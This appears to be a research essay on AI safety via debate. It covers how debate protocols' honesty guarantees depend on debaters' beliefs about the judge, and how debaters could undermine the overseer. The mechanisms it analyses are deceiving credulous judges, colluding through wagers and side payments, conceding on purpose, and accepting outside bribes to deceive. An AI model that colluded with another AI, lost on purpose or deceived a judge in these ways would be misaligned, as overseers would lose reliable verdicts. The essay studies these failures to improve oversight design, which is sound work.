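Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will be honest in the Nash equilibria of the original protocol, but a debater with mistaken beliefs about its opponent may not play its equilibrium strategy. Their complexity theorem supports a stronger claim, that when the judge is a fixed algorithm, the debater on the true side has a strategy that wins against every possible reply. This debater needs no beliefs about its opponent, but finding the strategy may take unlimited computing power.

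*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the computing power that the honest side needs. In one version of the protocol, debater A writes out every step of a long computation, including steps that depend on human judgement. Debater B points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can follow its strategy in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It wins every time if human answers are always the same. If they vary at random, it wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this figure. These results hold whatever the opponent does, so beliefs about the opponent again don't matter.

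This protocol requires A to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. If debaters instead split a question into parts and examine only some of them, they face the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor, so the honest debater cannot say which range contains one.

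*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving the debaters different roles. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. Her reward depends on how far off Bob was and on whether she named the right direction. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining subclaim.

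Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, so she gains little by hiding the flaw.

The protocol works for arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and the question is whether a majority do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint by defining stability with the overall probability of each subclaim instead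 of conditional probabilities.

The solution concept is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, Alice, commits to a strategy and the follower, Bob, then chooses the best response to it. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a response that stops her from profiting much by answering wrongly and doesn't require much more computation than she uses. But this response depends on Alice's strategy, and it deters her only if she expects Bob to find it. If she thinks Bob will misjudge the humans in the final round, she may expect to profit from a wrong answer.

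The guarantee is also an average over a distribution of questions. If the argument is stable and Alice can answer the subclaims for nearly all questions, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium, where ε is a small number the designer picks. The theorem uses the same distribution for both debaters, but they could also disagree about which questions will come up.

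*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) removes the dependence on the opponent and on the distribution of questions. Alice again splits her claim, but she now answers each subclaim. Bob checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers. If it is, Alice loses. If not, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the process repeats until a human can judge what remains.

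Suppose Alice argues that a majority of published papers support some conclusion because two thirds of them do. If there is no majority, at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supporting the conclusion don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false example by picking one at random. If she claims support from only 50 papers out of 99, she loses because her argument is too sensitive to error, since a single mistake would overturn the majority.

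If the argument has d levels, each with sensitivity at most ρ, one run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 runs would catch a wrong answer with probability at least 99%.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her even in one run. For Bob, dominance depends on repetition. In a single run, he could do better than the prescribed strategy if he knew where Alice's error was and went straight to it, but after enough runs the prescribed strategy is almost certain to win anyway. The guarantee holds for each question separately, so neither debater needs accurate beliefs about the other or about which questions will come up.

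### Why these guarantees leave out doubt about the judge

The three later theorems, like the original, assume a fixed judge whose decisions the debaters can foresee. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question. The honest debater either can consult the same oracle or already knows its answers.

In their image experiment, Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance and kept it fixed. The debaters chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the judge. Because both debaters could check the judge's reactions directly, they could not disagree about them.

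Real debaters would have to predict the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret the debaters' access to the oracle as representing what a model has learned about human judgement before or during debate training. In their example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, debater A leaves out a study and says that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, human raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

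If B sincerely believes that the share is 1/2, B will object, and both debaters will expect to win. Both are honest in the ordinary sense, because each reports its best estimate, but the protocol rewards only the one who predicts the raters better.

The proof allows very little error in this prediction. Suppose that changing the probabilities of the human answers by δ changes the probability of the final result by at most Kδ. With the published constants and K = 1, A can lose when its estimate is off by as little as 1/600. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether it is enough for debaters to know the judge only approximately, and whether debate can work if the judge sometimes errs.

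The oracle also determines which answers count as correct. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether one study has a serious flaw, and a careful judge would say yes while a credulous judge would say no. The theorems then apply to each judge separately, but the correct answers are opposite. A debater who expects the careful judge and a debater who expects the credulous one could defend opposite conclusions, and both would be honest by the theorems' definition. A proof that honesty is dominant before each possible judge would not establish which answer a debater should defend when it doesn't know which judge it will face.

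Stability gives some protection if this doubt is small. Suppose a debater assigns probability at most ε, for each question a human might have to settle, to the actual judge answering differently from a careful one. By the definition of stability, the correct answer to the whole question then changes with probability at most ρ^d·ε. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, a doubt of 0.1% on each question gives a bound of 6.4% for the conclusion. With a doubt of 2%, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

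A judge can reduce the debaters' doubt by publicly committing to a rule. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, consider a politician who asks two economists for examples of how minimum wage increases affected productivity. Of 40 relevant cases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician has time to check only four from each.

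Under one of their rules, the politician publishes a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. Each economist does best by submitting the highest-ranked set that supports its side, whatever it believes about the other economist. The economist with more supporting cases can form 35,960 such sets and the other only 70, so the first wins with probability 99.8%.

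A rule that works without such beliefs can be less accurate. Heckett and Conitzer show that if the debaters can see each other's available arguments, a judge can make the error shrink faster than any power of the ratio between the two sides' numbers of arguments. If they cannot, the error in general shrinks only in proportion to that ratio. Both results assume that the judge can verify every argument and commit to the rule. If the debaters doubt that the judge will follow the rule, they are again uncertain about the judge.

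### Debaters who disagree about a biased judge

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts from the wrong prior but updates correctly on the evidence. In their model, each debater gives an answer, the debaters take turns revealing facts, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief gains what the other loses. The judge is a parameter of the game rather than a player. When the pieces of evidence are independent, a debater's best answer is the belief the judge will end up with.

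Suppose debaters A and B are asked how likely a claim is to be true, and their best evidence multiplies the odds by 4. A judge who starts at 50% ends at 80%, and one who starts at 20% ends at 50%. If A expects a judge who starts at 50% and B expects one who starts at 20%, A answers 80% and B answers 50%. Each expects to gain 0.3, so their expected gains add up to 0.6, even though the actual payoffs always add up to zero. If they both knew that the judge started at 20%, they would both answer 50%, and the overseer would get an inaccurate answer even though the debaters were right about the judge.

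If the answer depends on at most N facts and each debater has N turns, either debater can reveal everything relevant. Neither the judge's prior nor the debaters' disagreement about it then matters, provided that the prior doesn't rule out the truth.

This protection can disappear if there is just one more fact than turns. Suppose a claim is true only if N + 1 conditions all hold. The honest debater cannot show all of them in N turns, and the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. Kovařík and Carey show that the judge can then end up as wrong as possible.

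Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges to counter people's tendency to favour arguments for what they already believe. In the two-judge example, this could increase the perceived surplus. Suppose A thinks that 90% of available judges are careful, B thinks that 20% are, and three randomly chosen judges vote independently. A's expectation rises from 0.84 to about 0.93, and B's rises from 0.58 to about 0.62. The threshold for honesty stays at 1/3, because a majority vote favours whichever side a single judge would favour, so B still has no reason to become honest.

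Small changes in what debaters assume about the judge can reverse a result. In Sornwanee's *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), debaters announce answers one after another and then present evidence if their answers differ. The judge ignores that the debaters chose which evidence to present. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the judge's score for a false answer and 1 + λ for a true one, so the truth is easier to support if λ is positive.

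Sornwanee finds that if λ is positive and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, they all state the truth when the number of debaters is even and all state a falsehood when it is odd. If λ is negative and they slightly prefer the judge to be right, the pattern reverses. These results assume two possible answers, a long enough debate, and debaters who correctly predict how later debaters will respond.

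Suppose instead that the first of two debaters thinks λ is positive and the second thinks it is negative. If each knows the other's opinion, the first states the truth and the second contradicts it. Both are certain they will win, so the probabilities they assign to their own victories add up to 2, the maximum possible. If λ is in fact positive, the truthful debater still wins.

### A test with trained models

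In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models under prover-estimator debate, but the models barely learned to play the game. The training used QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator began as copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Two larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and settled the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

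Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. After every round, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the judge's rulings. Every five rounds, they trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities and for making arguments that led to a correct answer.

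The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Versions with three billion and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability of about 50%.

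Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory do not guarantee that models will learn to follow them, and their results support this for their set-up. Their claim that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale is harder to accept, because they list small models and short debates among their limitations and found that the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. In the abstract, they describe agents that settle into strategies for exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it cannot have learned much of a strategy.

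The experiment reveals little about the effect of differing beliefs. Guan and Hou did not measure what the prover expected of the estimator or the judge, and both agents started as copies of the same model. They trained the estimator directly on the judge's rulings rather than rewarding it for winning, so they did not test its incentives in the game. Because the prover responded so weakly to rewards, the experiment cannot show whether mistaken beliefs would lead it to deceive. A better test would need debaters that demonstrably learn to win, and would give them different experience of careful and gullible judges before they debate each other.

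### When disagreement brings out evidence

Disagreement can also encourage people to produce evidence. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) shows that, under fairly general conditions, an agent expects more informative evidence to move other people's beliefs, on average, closer to its own prior.

Suppose debater A assigns a claim a probability of 0.8, debater B assigns it 0.1, and the judge starts at 0.3. A test would identify the truth 90% of the time. If the result favours the claim, the judge moves to 0.79, and if not, to 0.05. A puts the probability of a favourable result at 0.74, and so expects the judge to end at 0.60 on average. B puts it at 0.18, and so expects the judge to end at 0.18 on average. Both debaters therefore want the judge to see the result. If all three had started at 0.3, nobody would have expected the test to move the judge in either direction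 on average, and neither debater would have had a reason to pay for it.

But the debater who commissions a test may not want to reveal the result. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser who shares the decision maker's preferences but has a different prior. A larger difference of opinion makes the adviser work harder to obtain information but also more inclined to hide it. Suppose A runs the test privately and an unfavourable result lowers A's probability from 0.8 to 0.31. If A stays silent and the judge doesn't treat the silence as bad news, the judge remains at 0.3, close to what A now believes. Revealing the result would move the judge to 0.05, which A considers much too low. A would therefore prefer to stay silent even if it had no wish to mislead the judge.

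Debate can make it harder for a debater to withhold an unfavorable result, because an opponent who has the same result gains by revealing it. Disagreement about the question itself gives debaters an incentive to produce evidence, but only if both expect the judge to interpret it correctly. A debater who expects the judge to go by fluency has no reason to run a test, because they would not expect the result to change the judge's decision.

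## Wagers between debaters

In 2020, Kovařík illustrated his warning about non-zero-sum rules with a debater who notices a serious flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing out the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater speaks up if confusion leads to a draw, but does better to keep quiet if confusion means that both debaters lose.

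Donald Hobson replied in the comments that zero-sum rules are not enough, because AIs with exactly opposite goals can still cooperate if they assign different probabilities to events. Suppose one AI believes that a physical constant equals 123 and its opponent believes that it equals 124. They could build a third AI that measures the constant and presses the reward button only if the result is 123, and each would expect to get what it wants. Hobson added that they must still disagree after learning each other's beliefs, which can happen when they have different priors.

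Kovařík accepted the point and gave his own example. If he believes something is chocolate, and someone who hates him believes it is poison, both are happy for him to eat it. He had assumed that the debaters would be copies of each other, which he thought would rule out most such cases.

Debaters could bet in two ways. An in-debate wager makes the verdict depend on an event they disagree about. A side wager is a transfer between them outside the overseer's rewards.

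### Letting the verdict settle a bet

Debaters can wager without currency by staking the reward for winning. Suppose the judge will check halfway through the debate whether a journal has retracted a study. Debater A thinks the probability of a retraction is 0.8, and debater B thinks it is 0.3. If they debate honestly, each expects to win with probability 0.5. They instead agree that B will concede if the journal has retracted the study and A will concede if it has not. A now expects to win with probability 0.8, and B with probability 0.7.

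Their expectations add up to 1.5, so the perceived surplus is 0.5, which equals the difference between their probabilities for E. No wager on E within a single debate can produce a surplus larger than that difference, but a bet with money can.

The debaters can still find a wager if both think E is likely, but they must change the odds. Suppose A gives E a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.6. If A wins whenever E occurs, B expects only 0.4 and refuses. They could instead agree that a random draw gives A a 70% chance of winning if E occurs, and that B always wins if it does not. A then expects 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and B expects 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, so both expect to do better than in an honest debate.

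The overseer gets a verdict about E instead of about the question. If E has nothing to do with the question, and each debater is equally likely to be defending the right answer, the judge picks the right answer half the time.

Besides a disagreement that survives the offer, the debaters must be able to make the verdict depend on E. A debater cannot win whenever it likes, but it can usually lose by conceding or arguing badly, so the agreement relies on one debater losing on purpose. That debater must learn about E before the debate ends, and the judge must accept the concession. If a judge who checks the answers independently sides with the conceding debater 10% of the time, A's expectation falls from 0.8 to 0.74 and B's from 0.7 to 0.66, which still makes the wager attractive to both.

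The debaters can also wager on which kind of judge they face, and then neither needs to observe the event. Suppose A thinks the judge is careful with probability 0.9 and B thinks so with probability 0.2. In the earlier example with two kinds of judge, A argues honestly and B deceptively, and they expect to win with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.58. Both could raise their expected chances by agreeing to divide the judges between them. A would offer only checkable sources in dull prose, and B would offer only fluent assertion. If a careful judge then always chose A and a credulous judge always chose B, A would expect to win with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8.

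### Whether the debaters would keep the agreement

Each debater has a reason to break this kind of agreement. In the example with the retracted study, suppose a debater who breaks the deal alone wins with probability 0.9, because its opponent has not prepared a real case. If both break it, they have an honest debate and each wins with probability 0.5. Each cell gives A's expected payoff and then B's, each calculated from that debater's own beliefs:

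| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| A breaks the deal | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each do better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, so both break it and expect 0.5, although both would have preferred the wager. In a single debate with no means of enforcement, this incentive to cheat protects the overseer.

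Repeated debates can remove this protection. Suppose the same two debaters meet again and again, and each keeps the deal until the other breaks it, after which they debate honestly forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a debater gives to its reward in the next debate relative to the present one. A debater who expects v from each wager does at least as well by keeping the deal if:

v ≥ 0.9(1 − δ) + 0.5δ, or equivalently δ ≥ (0.9 − v) / 0.4

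The required δ is 0.25 for A, whose v is 0.8, and 0.5 for B, whose v is 0.7. The deal needs both debaters, so it holds if both discount factors are at least 0.5. The threat to return to honest debate is credible because honest debate is an equilibrium of the single game. If the debaters care equally about present and future rewards, δ can also stand for the chance that they will debate each other again, and a 50% chance is enough.

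These thresholds assume that a debater decides whether to cheat before it learns about E. If it can wait, it has more to gain by cheating after losing the bet, because conceding then gets it nothing. If cheating at that point still wins with probability 0.9, A needs a discount factor of at least 0.75 and B needs one of at least about 0.82 for the deal to hold. The deal also fails if both debaters know which debate will be their last. Neither has a reason to concede in that debate, so conceding in the one before it can't earn a later reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier debate.

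Repetition also gives the debaters evidence about the events they bet on. Suppose they bet on a new study each time, and each gives its initial opinion about the retraction rate as much weight as ten observations. If six of the first ten studies have been retracted, A's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and B's rises from 0.3 to 0.45. B now expects only 0.55 from the wager, and even if it ignored further learning, it would need a discount factor of 0.875 to keep the deal. After a total of 90 studies with the same retraction rate, A's probability is 0.62 and B's is 0.57. B would then rather debate honestly than continue on the original terms.

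This kind of learning need not remove every disagreement. *Subjective games and equilibria* (1995) shows that players who repeatedly do what seems best to them converge to a subjective equilibrium. Players in such an equilibrium can remain wrong about things their play never tests. Debaters who keep betting on the same sort of event will probably stop disagreeing about it, but they could then bet on events they have rarely seen.

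Some wagers within a debate need no enforcement. In 1974, Aumann considered players who base their moves on events whose probabilities they dispute, such as horse races and elections. Forges and Ray (2024) explain in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* that his framework also covers players who agree on the probabilities. In a two-person zero-sum game, coordinating on outside events can let both players expect more than they get in a Nash equilibrium if they disagree about the probabilities, but not if they agree.

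For example, suppose the outcome of a debate between A and B depends on their closing statements. Each debater chooses to talk about either costs or risks, without seeing the other's choice. A wins if they choose the same topic, and otherwise B wins. Each debater privately consults a different adviser, who is equally likely to recommend either topic. A thinks the advisers agree 80% of the time, and B thinks 30%.

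If both follow their advisers, A expects to win with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7. If A instead did the opposite of what its adviser recommends, it would expect to win with probability only 0.2, and B would expect only 0.3 from doing the same, so neither wants to deviate. The debaters do not have to trust each other or meet again. But this works because the game is pure guesswork and each believes that the guesses favour its side. A debater that has to concede a debate it could win still has a reason to cheat.

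### Betting on the verdict

For a side wager, the debaters need something to transfer, such as money, computing time or credit in another task. Suppose A thinks it will win with probability 0.7, B thinks it will win with probability 0.6, and they agree that the loser will pay the winner S. A expects to gain 0.7S − 0.3S = 0.4S, and B expects to gain 0.2S. The average opening estimate of winning in Prasad and Nguyen was 72.9%. If two debaters both acted on that estimate, each would expect to gain about 46 cents for every dollar of S.

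If the overseer gives the winner a reward of 1 and the debaters bet S against each other, the winner ends up with 1 + S and the loser with −S. The bet therefore raises the difference between winning and losing from 1 to 1 + 2S. Debate relies on the debaters' wish to win, but strengthening that wish doesn't necessarily help the overseer, because the bet rewards whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

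In the earlier example, a debater who puts the share of careful judges at 0.2 expects deception to raise its chance of winning by 0.08. A bet with S = 1 triples the value of that advantage to 0.24. If the overseer also audits debates and the expected penalty for deception is 0.1, the penalty deters this debater only when there is no bet.

Higher stakes help if a debater expects honesty to win but being honest takes effort. A debater who puts the share of careful judges at 0.9 expects honesty to raise its chance of winning by 0.34. If checking its sources takes effort worth 0.4, it won't check them without a wager. With S = 1, the same advantage is worth 1.02, so it does. A side wager between optimists therefore strengthens each debater's incentive to follow the policy it already expects to win. An overseer who doesn't know what the debaters believe about the judge can't tell which policy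 that is.

Pessimistic debaters can insure each other. Two pessimists cannot be in equilibrium in a symmetric debate, but if the overseer assigns the sides, each debater may think that the judge is biased against its side. Suppose A thinks it will win with probability 0.4, B thinks it will win with probability 0.3, and they agree that the winner will pay the loser S. A expects to gain 0.6S − 0.4S = 0.2S, and B expects to gain 0.7S − 0.3S = 0.4S.

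The winner now keeps 1 − S and the loser receives S, so the advantage of winning is 1 − 2S. If S is 1/2, each debater gets 1/2 whatever the verdict. If S is more than 1/2, both prefer to lose. With S = 0.6, the loser gets 0.6 and the winner gets only 0.4. The game is still constant-sum, since the payoffs add up to 1, but each debater benefits from making the other side look right.

Insurance can also weaken debate before S reaches 1/2. With S = 0.4, winning is worth only 0.2 more than losing. For a debater that believes 90% of judges are careful, the advantage of honesty falls from 0.34 to 0.068. The debater would still prefer to win, but it would stop checking its sources if the effort outweighed that smaller advantage.

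### Wagers in lawsuits

People on opposite sides of a lawsuit sometimes sign contracts of this kind. In a high-low agreement, the plaintiff accepts a maximum payment and the defendant accepts a minimum one, whatever the court decides. *Trial and Settlement* (Prescott, Spier and Yoon, 2014) describes the case of Delbert Sanders, whose pickup truck was hit from behind by a larger truck in 2004. He demanded $1.3 million and the defendants offered $500,000. Before the verdict, they agreed on a minimum of $300,000 and a maximum of $1.5 million. The jury awarded $5.25 million, so the defendants paid $1.5 million.

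In the model of Prescott and colleagues, a court can make a high award or a low one, and the plaintiff and defendant may disagree about the probability of the high award. Let these probabilities be p for the plaintiff and d for the defendant, and let r be the sum of the two sides' risk aversion. Ignoring the court's own figures, the ideal gap between what the defendant pays after a high award and after a low one is:

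gap = (1/r) · ln[(1/d − 1) / (1/p − 1)]

If p = 0.8, d = 0.3 and r = 0.01 per thousand dollars, the gap is about $223,000. The litigants therefore want to narrow the range if the court would award either nothing or $1 million, and widen it if the court would award either nothing or $100,000. Narrowing the range reduces the risk but still leaves each side with a bet on its own case. If neither litigant disliked risk and both were optimistic, they would want to spread the awards as far apart as possible, although laws against gambling might stop them.

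If the plaintiff is less confident than the defendant expects, the formula gives a negative gap. The plaintiff then receives more when the court awards less, like the debater who is paid for losing. Prescott and colleagues exclude such contracts from their main analysis because litigants might sabotage their own cases. In their model, pessimists instead settle out of court for a fixed amount.

In a lawsuit, a fixed settlement ends the dispute and saves both sides the cost of a trial. The equivalent in the debate example is a side wager with S = 1/2. The overseer still wants a verdict to learn the answer, but with this wager in place, the two debaters would have no stake in the result.

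If p equals d, the gap in the formula is zero, so litigants who agree about the odds and dislike risk want to fix the payment in advance. A common prior would not stop risk-averse debaters from wanting to do the same. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only once the agents' holdings are efficient. The problem does not arise for debaters who care only about their expected reward.

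Prescott and colleagues also examined a large American insurer's records of claims that closed between January 2004 and March 2009. The parties discussed a high-low agreement in 935 claims and signed one in 246, of which 99 ended in a trial or arbitration. The maximum payment averaged about $161,000 and the minimum about $44,000. The payment fell between the two limits in 68% of the claims that a court or arbitrator decided under an agreement. The parties discussed such agreements more often when a claim looked cheap to litigate but hard to predict, as the model implies.

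These records show that opponents can negotiate a contract about a verdict while still contesting it. They do not show how often different beliefs were the reason for the agreements, because Prescott and colleagues could not observe what the litigants expected or how much they disliked risk. The agreements also reduced the stakes of the trial, so they are better evidence for insurance between opponents than for bets that raise the stakes.

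### Bets on what a debater will do

Debaters may want to bet on whether the judge is careful but have no way to prove it afterwards. They could bet instead on something visible in the transcript, such as whether a debater cites sources. If a debater would cite sources only before a careful judge, a bet on whether it cites them is an indirect bet on the judge. But the debater can change its behaviour to win the bet.

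Eliaz and Spiegler (2007) modelled bets of this kind in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*. An agent and a speculator with different priors about the state of the world can bet before the agent learns the true state and chooses between two actions. They can base payments on the agent's action but not on the state. In one example, a fashion retailer promises to pay a supplier a penalty if its order is too small. This amounts to a bet on demand, which the retailer can win by ordering more than it can sell.

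Suppose a debater will find out which kind of judge it faces before it chooses how to argue. Its chances of winning are:

| | Careful judge | Credulous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cites sources | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Relies on style | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Without a bet, the debater cites sources before a careful judge and relies on style before a credulous one. The manipulation cost is what the debater gives up by changing its behaviour to win a bet. Here it is 0.4 before the careful judge and 0.1 before the credulous one.

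Let q be the speculator's probability that the judge is careful and p be the debater's. Let t(cites) and t(style) be what the debater pays the speculator after each way of arguing, with negative numbers for payments to the debater. If the bet does not change the debater's behaviour, the two sides' expected gains add up to:

(q − p) · (t(cites) − t(style))

Suppose q = 0.8 and p = 0.3. Both sides would like to make t(cites) much larger than t(style), and if the debater could commit to its original behaviour, the stakes would have no limit. But if the difference is more than 0.4, the debater relies on style even before a careful judge. It then behaves the same way before both judges, so the two sides have nothing left to bet on, and a speculator who foresees this refuses the bet.

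The best sustainable bet therefore sets the difference at 0.4. For example, the debater could pay 0.18 if it cites sources and receive 0.22 if it relies on style. The speculator expects to gain 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.10, and so does the debater. If their beliefs were reversed, the debater would bet on citations, and the difference could be at most 0.1 in the other direction, because a larger reward for citing sources would make the debater cite them before a credulous judge too.

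Eliaz and Spiegler show that in their model the best bet never makes the agent take an action that would have been worse for it without the bet. This is only partly reassuring for an overseer, because the bet can still weaken the agent's reason to behave well. In the example, when the judge is careful, the bet reduces the debater's gain from citing sources from 0.4 to zero, so the debater is only just willing to keep citing them. If finding the sources takes even a little effort that the calculation left out, it stops. The result also depends on the speculator foreseeing the manipulation, because one who overlooked it might accept a larger bet and give the debater a clear reason to change its behaviour.

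Bets are harder to arrange if the debater and the speculator don't know each other's probabilities, because each must then be willing to reveal its own. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that this becomes easier as the two manipulation costs become more equal. If the costs are equal, the two sides can get the full gain from the best bet whatever the distribution of beliefs. They do this by bidding in a sealed auction for the right to receive a prize equal to the manipulation cost if the agent takes one of the actions, and then splitting the auction revenue.

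If one of the costs is zero, no mechanism achieves the full gain. A similar problem arises in a sale when the buyer understates what the good is worth to it and the seller overstates it. When the costs are equal, each side might either buy or sell the right to the prize, so neither has a clear reason to exaggerate in one direction. An overseer could in principle hinder the best bet by making the costs unequal, but some smaller bets would remain possible.

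### When honesty was best before every judge

The result that the best bet does not distort behaviour depends on an assumption that a good debate protocol would violate. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that neither action is best in both states. The aim of debate is to make honesty the best policy before every judge. Suppose a protocol has achieved this, so that a debater's chances of winning are:

| | Careful judge | Credulous judge |
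|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Deceptive | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Without a bet, the debater is honest whatever it believes about the judge, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which kind of judge it met. Suppose a speculator offers a contract under which the debater pays 0.14 if it is honest and receives 0.26 if it deceives. Before a careful judge, the debater gets 0.46 from either honesty (0.6 − 0.14) or deception (0.2 + 0.26), so it is still willing to be honest. Before a credulous judge, it gets 0.26 from honesty and 0.56 from deception, so it deceives.

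If the speculator thinks the judge is careful with probability 0.8, it expects to gain 0.8 × 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.06. The debater, which puts that probability at 0.3, expects 0.46 without the contract and 0.3 × 0.46 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.53 with it, a gain of 0.07. Both accept, and the debater now deceives credulous judges even though honesty gave it a better chance of winning.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2009), in *Bargaining over bets*, show that if a two-player game has the same unique equilibrium in both states, the players cannot use their equilibrium behaviour to bet on the state. Any bet on behaviour that makes them better off by their own beliefs must therefore distort what they do in at least one state. A proof that honesty is a dominant strategy under the overseer's rewards does not cover debaters who bet with each other, because the side payment changes their rewards.

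The contract is worthwhile only if the debater's expected loss from deception is smaller than the value of the disagreement. In the example, the debater loses 0.1 by deceiving a credulous judge. If the protocol raised this loss to 0.4, the speculator and the debater would have no worthwhile contract of this kind, because the debater would expect to lose 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 by deceiving credulous judges, while the disagreement would be worth at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Large margins in favour of honesty before every judge therefore give some protection, but a larger disagreement can overcome them.

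### When both sides can manipulate the result

In a debate, both parties to a bet can influence the verdict. The later article by Eliaz and Spiegler covers bets between two players who can each affect the outcome. In one example, two colleagues bet on whether they will finish a project that requires effort from both, so either can make it fail. A colleague who has bet on failure will stop working if they would win more from the bet than they would lose from the project failing.

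A debater can also lose on purpose more easily than it can win, which is the reason for the threshold of S = 1/2 for two pessimists. Suppose a debater would win with probability w if it tried. Losing on purpose lowers its expected reward by w but raises its expected return from the insurance by 2Sw, because it receives S in the cases where it would have paid S. If S is more than 1/2, the debater gains by losing on purpose.

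Debaters who foresee this would not agree to a sum above 1/2. Above that, both would try to lose, but one would still win, so they could no longer rely on the odds that made the insurance attractive. At S = 1/2, each is guaranteed a payoff of 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 and 0.3 they expected without the insurance. If they don't foresee how the bet will change their behaviour, they may agree to a larger sum, and the overseer will have two debaters trying to lose.

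The same limit does not apply to optimists who bet on themselves. Each already wants to win but cannot guarantee it. If they are not risk-averse and have ample funds, both want to raise S, whatever its current level. An overseer who wants to limit these bets has to cap them or make transfers costly.

These limits also assume that each player changes its behaviour alone. Eliaz and Spiegler note that side payments can support collusion as well as speculation. The retraction wager failed in a single debate because each debater did better by breaking the deal, but side payments can change that. Suppose each debater deposits a sum with a third party, who gives it to the other debater if only the depositor breaks the deal. If each deposit is more than 0.4, each debater does better by keeping the deal, whatever the other does. Debaters who could trust a third party in this way would not need repeated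 debates or patience to sustain the deal.

Speculators outside the debate could cause more trouble. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that if two agents bet on a third agent's action, neither can manipulate the result directly, so their stakes may have no limit. The bettors can also use part of their expected gains to give the third agent an incentive to act differently in different states.

In the example where honesty was best with both judges, a payment of slightly more than 0.1 for deception would make the debater deceive credulous judges but stay honest with careful ones. Two speculators who disagreed about the judge could then bet on whether the debater would deceive. Suppose one thought the judge was careful with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3. If the first paid the second 5.5 for a contract that returned 10 if the debater stayed honest, each would expect to gain 2.5,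 before paying the debater. They could easily afford the payment, and the debater would accept it without any view on which of them was right.

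## Who profits when agents with different beliefs bet

A bet on a verdict moves resources from one agent to another. However large the perceived surplus, the bettors' realised surplus (their combined actual gain) is zero unless the bet has another effect, such as making them work harder, spreading a risk they dislike or using up resources. For this reason, some welfare criteria give no weight to gains that exist only because people disagree.

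### A middleman with a certain profit

Suppose debater A thinks it will win with probability 0.8, and debater B thinks A will win with probability 0.3, so B puts its own chance at 0.7. A middleman sells A a ticket for 0.75 that pays 1 if A wins, and sells B a ticket for 0.65 that pays 1 if B wins. The middleman collects 1.40, pays out 1 whoever wins, and keeps 0.40.

| | A | B | Middleman | Total |
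|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, by each one's own beliefs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Actual gain if A wins | 0.25 | −0.65 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Actual gain if B wins | −0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 |

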